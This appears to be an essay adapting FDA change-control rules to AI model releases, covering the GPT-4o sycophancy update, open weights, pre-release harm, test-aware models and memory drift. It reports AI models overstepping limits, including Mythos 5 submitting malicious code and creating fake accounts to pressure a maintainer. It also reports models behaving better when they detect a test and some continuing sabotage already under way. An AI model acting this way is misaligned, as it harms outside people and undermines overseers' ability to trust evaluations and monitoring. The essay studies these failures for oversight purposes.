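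The combined model then looked good in automated tests of its behaviour and of abilities such as maths and coding. Safety tests focused mainly on malicious users. In a small trial, ordinary users seemed to like the new version, but some experts who tried it by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. The company chose to rely on good metrics despite the unease of a few testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

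The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a quick fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT's users could recognise the flattery themselves, but a small fall in the X-ray program's sensitivity would take far longer to confirm.

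A change plan would have helped only if it contained the right test. The FDA's rule on combined effects would not have been enough, because OpenAI did test the combined model. A pass mark fixed in advance could even have made matters worse if it had measured users' approval, because OpenAI had trained the model to win approval and the test would mostly have confirmed that the training worked.

A good reviewer would have asked OpenAI for a separate test of each of its own rules of behaviour, and would have found that it had none for sycophancy. Suppose the old version endorsed a harmful plan in 3% of 2,000 test conversations and the new one did so in 9%. If the largest allowed increase were one percentage point, the update would have failed, however many people liked it. The update plan could also have required OpenAI to hold the release until it had explained why testers were uneasy.

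OpenAI has since promised much of this. It said it would add sycophancy tests, let behaviour problems block a release even without firm numbers, and announce subtle updates, which it had not done in April. These changes are sensible, but the company would still decide for itself whether to make an exception when a popular update is ready for release.

### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could undo its mistake because GPT-4o ran on its own servers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run them. Developers cannot switch off those copies, or copies made from stolen weights. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the platforms that host openly published models to remove dangerous ones, which would slow the spread of new copies but not affect existing ones.

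When a released model can't be withdrawn, nearly all the proof of its safety has to come before release, and testers have to judge the most dangerous version that someone could make from its weights at a realistic cost. If a model solves 20% of the problems in a test of dangerous biology, but 60% after a week of retraining, the release decision should be based on the 60%.

A developer could first run the model on its own servers for several months, then decide separately whether to publish the weights. Independent researchers would have to wait longer for them. That delay would be hard to justify for a model with weak dangerous abilities, but it is a small drawback for one near a serious threshold, because the developer can't withdraw the model after publishing the weights.

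### Harm before release

Approval before sale comes too late to prevent harm that a model does while its developer is testing it or using it to write code. As Carpenter and Ezell observe, a drug that fails in development threatens hardly anyone because it sits on a shelf. But an AI model in development can attack outside systems, and a thief can use a model that its developer decided never to sell.

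UK AISI ran into this problem in July 2026, although the worst-behaved model in its tests was already on the market. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using several models with internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in ten runs a model acted without permission against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case the institute describes, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute says nobody suffered real harm.

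Anthropic found four other incidents in tests built by one of its partners. The partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that the incidents of 2026 had different causes, but that nobody was monitoring the tests in any of them.

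Drug law's rules on trials are a better model here than its rules on sale. A company needs the FDA's permission before it gives a new drug to people in a trial. A similar rule could require a developer to get permission, or at least an outside review, before it gives an untested model internet access or lets staff leave it working unsupervised. The reviewer would look mainly at the model's isolation, monitoring and off switch, since little evidence about the model itself would exist yet.

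Such a review would still miss things. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, during monitored use by staff. It argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on gradual release, live monitoring and permission that has to be renewed. Renewal is the most useful for a model whose tools and tasks keep changing, because the developer must provide new evidence each time the permission expires.

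Some current proposals would require developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to help build its successor. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally wary of new regulation but considers this more practical than a ban on self-improving AI. He asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. Under the FDA's approach, someone other than the developer would do both.

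### Models that recognise tests

An X-ray program can't tell whether an image comes from a patient or a test set, but a frontier model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as company files that look artificial, a task that is too convenient, or people who don't seem real. If it behaves better when it detects these signs, its score will overstate how well it behaves in actual use.

Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one of every 100 real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests as tests and behaves well in all of those. It will fail only about one test in 2,000. A developer that runs 1,000 tests has a 61% chance of seeing no failure at all. Running more tests would not correct the underestimate, because 100,000 tests would produce about 50 failures, which still suggests a risk 20 times smaller than the real one.

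In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a related problem that may be worse. They rebuilt the July challenge as a simulation, observed what the models did and asked them about the limits of the task. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

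A model can treat the real world as a test, as well as treating a test as real. This makes monitoring harder, because a person or program that reads the model's reasoning may see "this is only a simulation" and dismiss a real attack. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a flaw even if the model appeared to believe nothing was at stake.

When this advice is applied to a pass mark, an attack during a test should count fully against the model, but good behaviour should count for less if the model seems to have recognised the test. Newer models behaved better in the AISI scenario. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

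More realistic tests are a partial solution. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. UK AISI found no research sabotage in three Anthropic models, but warned that its method could miss a sophisticated model that commits sabotage only when confident of success.

In later tests, UK AISI again found no model that began sabotage unprompted. When it tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. Testing only for unprompted sabotage would not have revealed this difference.

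### A hidden flaw can look like drift

A model's values, here meaning what it tends to pursue or refuse across many situations, could be wrong from the start or become wrong later. Tests before release are meant to catch flaws left by training, and monitoring is meant to catch later drift. If the tests miss a flaw that then appears after release, it may be mistaken for drift.

Suppose monitoring finds one unauthorised action per 10,000 tasks in January and six in June. An update or the model's accumulated memory may have changed its behaviour, or people may now be giving it longer tasks with more access, which expose a flaw it already had in January. Returning to the January version would fix the first problem but not the second.

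The developer can try to find out by giving June's tasks to the stored January version. If that version misbehaves as often, the flaw was there from the beginning, but if it behaves well, something has probably changed. The developer can't repeat real purchases or attacks, so it has to simulate them. If the January version has the flaw but behaves well because it detects the simulation, the developer will wrongly conclude that the model has drifted, roll it back and release the same flaw again. Ordinary conversations are easier to test, because the January version can answer the same live requests while users see only the current version's replies.

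Testing before release can prove that a model behaves badly under certain conditions, but not that it will behave well under conditions it can distinguish from a test. Monitoring after release covers real conditions, but only once the model has acted. Neither testing nor monitoring would catch a model that waits for a single good opportunity to misbehave. Researchers are trying to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, which could one day provide evidence that doesn't depend on behaviour. Until such methods are reliable, the safest response to doubt about a model's values is to limit what it can access.

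### Memory without a release date

Memory is another source of change. Many assistants save notes from earlier conversations and give them to the model in later ones. The model's weights stay the same, but its answer to the same question can change as notes accumulate. A device regulator would call this local adaptation, with one version for each user instead of one for each hospital. Nobody releases these versions, so a rule requiring tests before each release doesn't cover them.

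There is little direct evidence on whether memory makes behaviour worse. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general increase. In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it also admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The experience with Mythos Preview is even weaker evidence, because it suggests that long use reveals behaviour that short tests miss, not that long use changes the behaviour.

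A developer could settle much of this by giving one model the same requests with an empty memory, a month of notes and a year of notes, and comparing the answers.

Continual learning goes further, because the model's weights change through use. In medicine this is still mostly an ambition. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a review of over 300 studies of AI agents for medical imaging, describes systems that improve through use as a goal that has not yet been reached.

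### An illustrative change plan

The following plan is an illustration with invented numbers. It applies the FDA's three documents to a chat assistant with persistent memory.

| Part | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | The weights stay fixed. The assistant may save up to 200 notes per user. Notes may change its tone and what it knows about the user, but not which tools it may use or what it must refuse. |
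| Modification Protocol | Every three months, the developer runs 4,000 requests with an empty memory and with realistic memories of one month and one year. The share of answers that endorse a false belief or a dangerous plan may rise by at most one percentage point above the original assistant's share with an empty memory. If the assistant fails, the developer switches memory off. |
| Impact Assessment | The developer examines how memory interacts with browsing, long tasks and training on users' ratings, and reports separate results for people in distress. |

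The test's 4,000 requests are enough for its margin. If memory makes no difference on average but changes the verdict on 6% of requests, the assistant has slightly more than an 80% chance of passing. The plan would also have caught a change like the GPT-4o update, because it measures harmful agreement directly.

The device approach first breaks down because there are too many versions to test. If an assistant stores thirty yes-or-no facts about each user, more than a billion different memories are possible, so the developer can test only typical ones. Suppose memory raises the rate of harmful agreement from 5% to 55% for one user in 100 and changes nothing for the rest. The average rises by half a percentage point, which the plan allows. But with 500 million users, five million people would have an assistant that endorses their harmful ideas more than half the time.

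The developer could test each user's assistant separately, asking it 100 questions each time it saves another 50 notes. That would easily reveal a jump to 55%, but not a rise from 5% to 8%. Testing every user's assistant once would take 50 billion answers, and the developer would have to run the tests on people's private notes. The assistant might also recognise the questions as a test because they have nothing to do with its user's life.

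Switching memory off restores the original behaviour only because the weights are fixed. Users lose a year of useful notes, and switching it off does not undo the effects of advice they have already followed. Saving dated copies of each memory would let the developer restore an earlier one, but only if it knew when the trouble began.

If the assistant learned by changing its weights, the plan would not work, because there would be no separate memory to empty and each day's model would be a new version. The developer could instead collect what the assistant had learned, train a candidate once a month and test it before installing it. Users would wait up to a month for each improvement, but there would again be a release date and a fixed version to examine.
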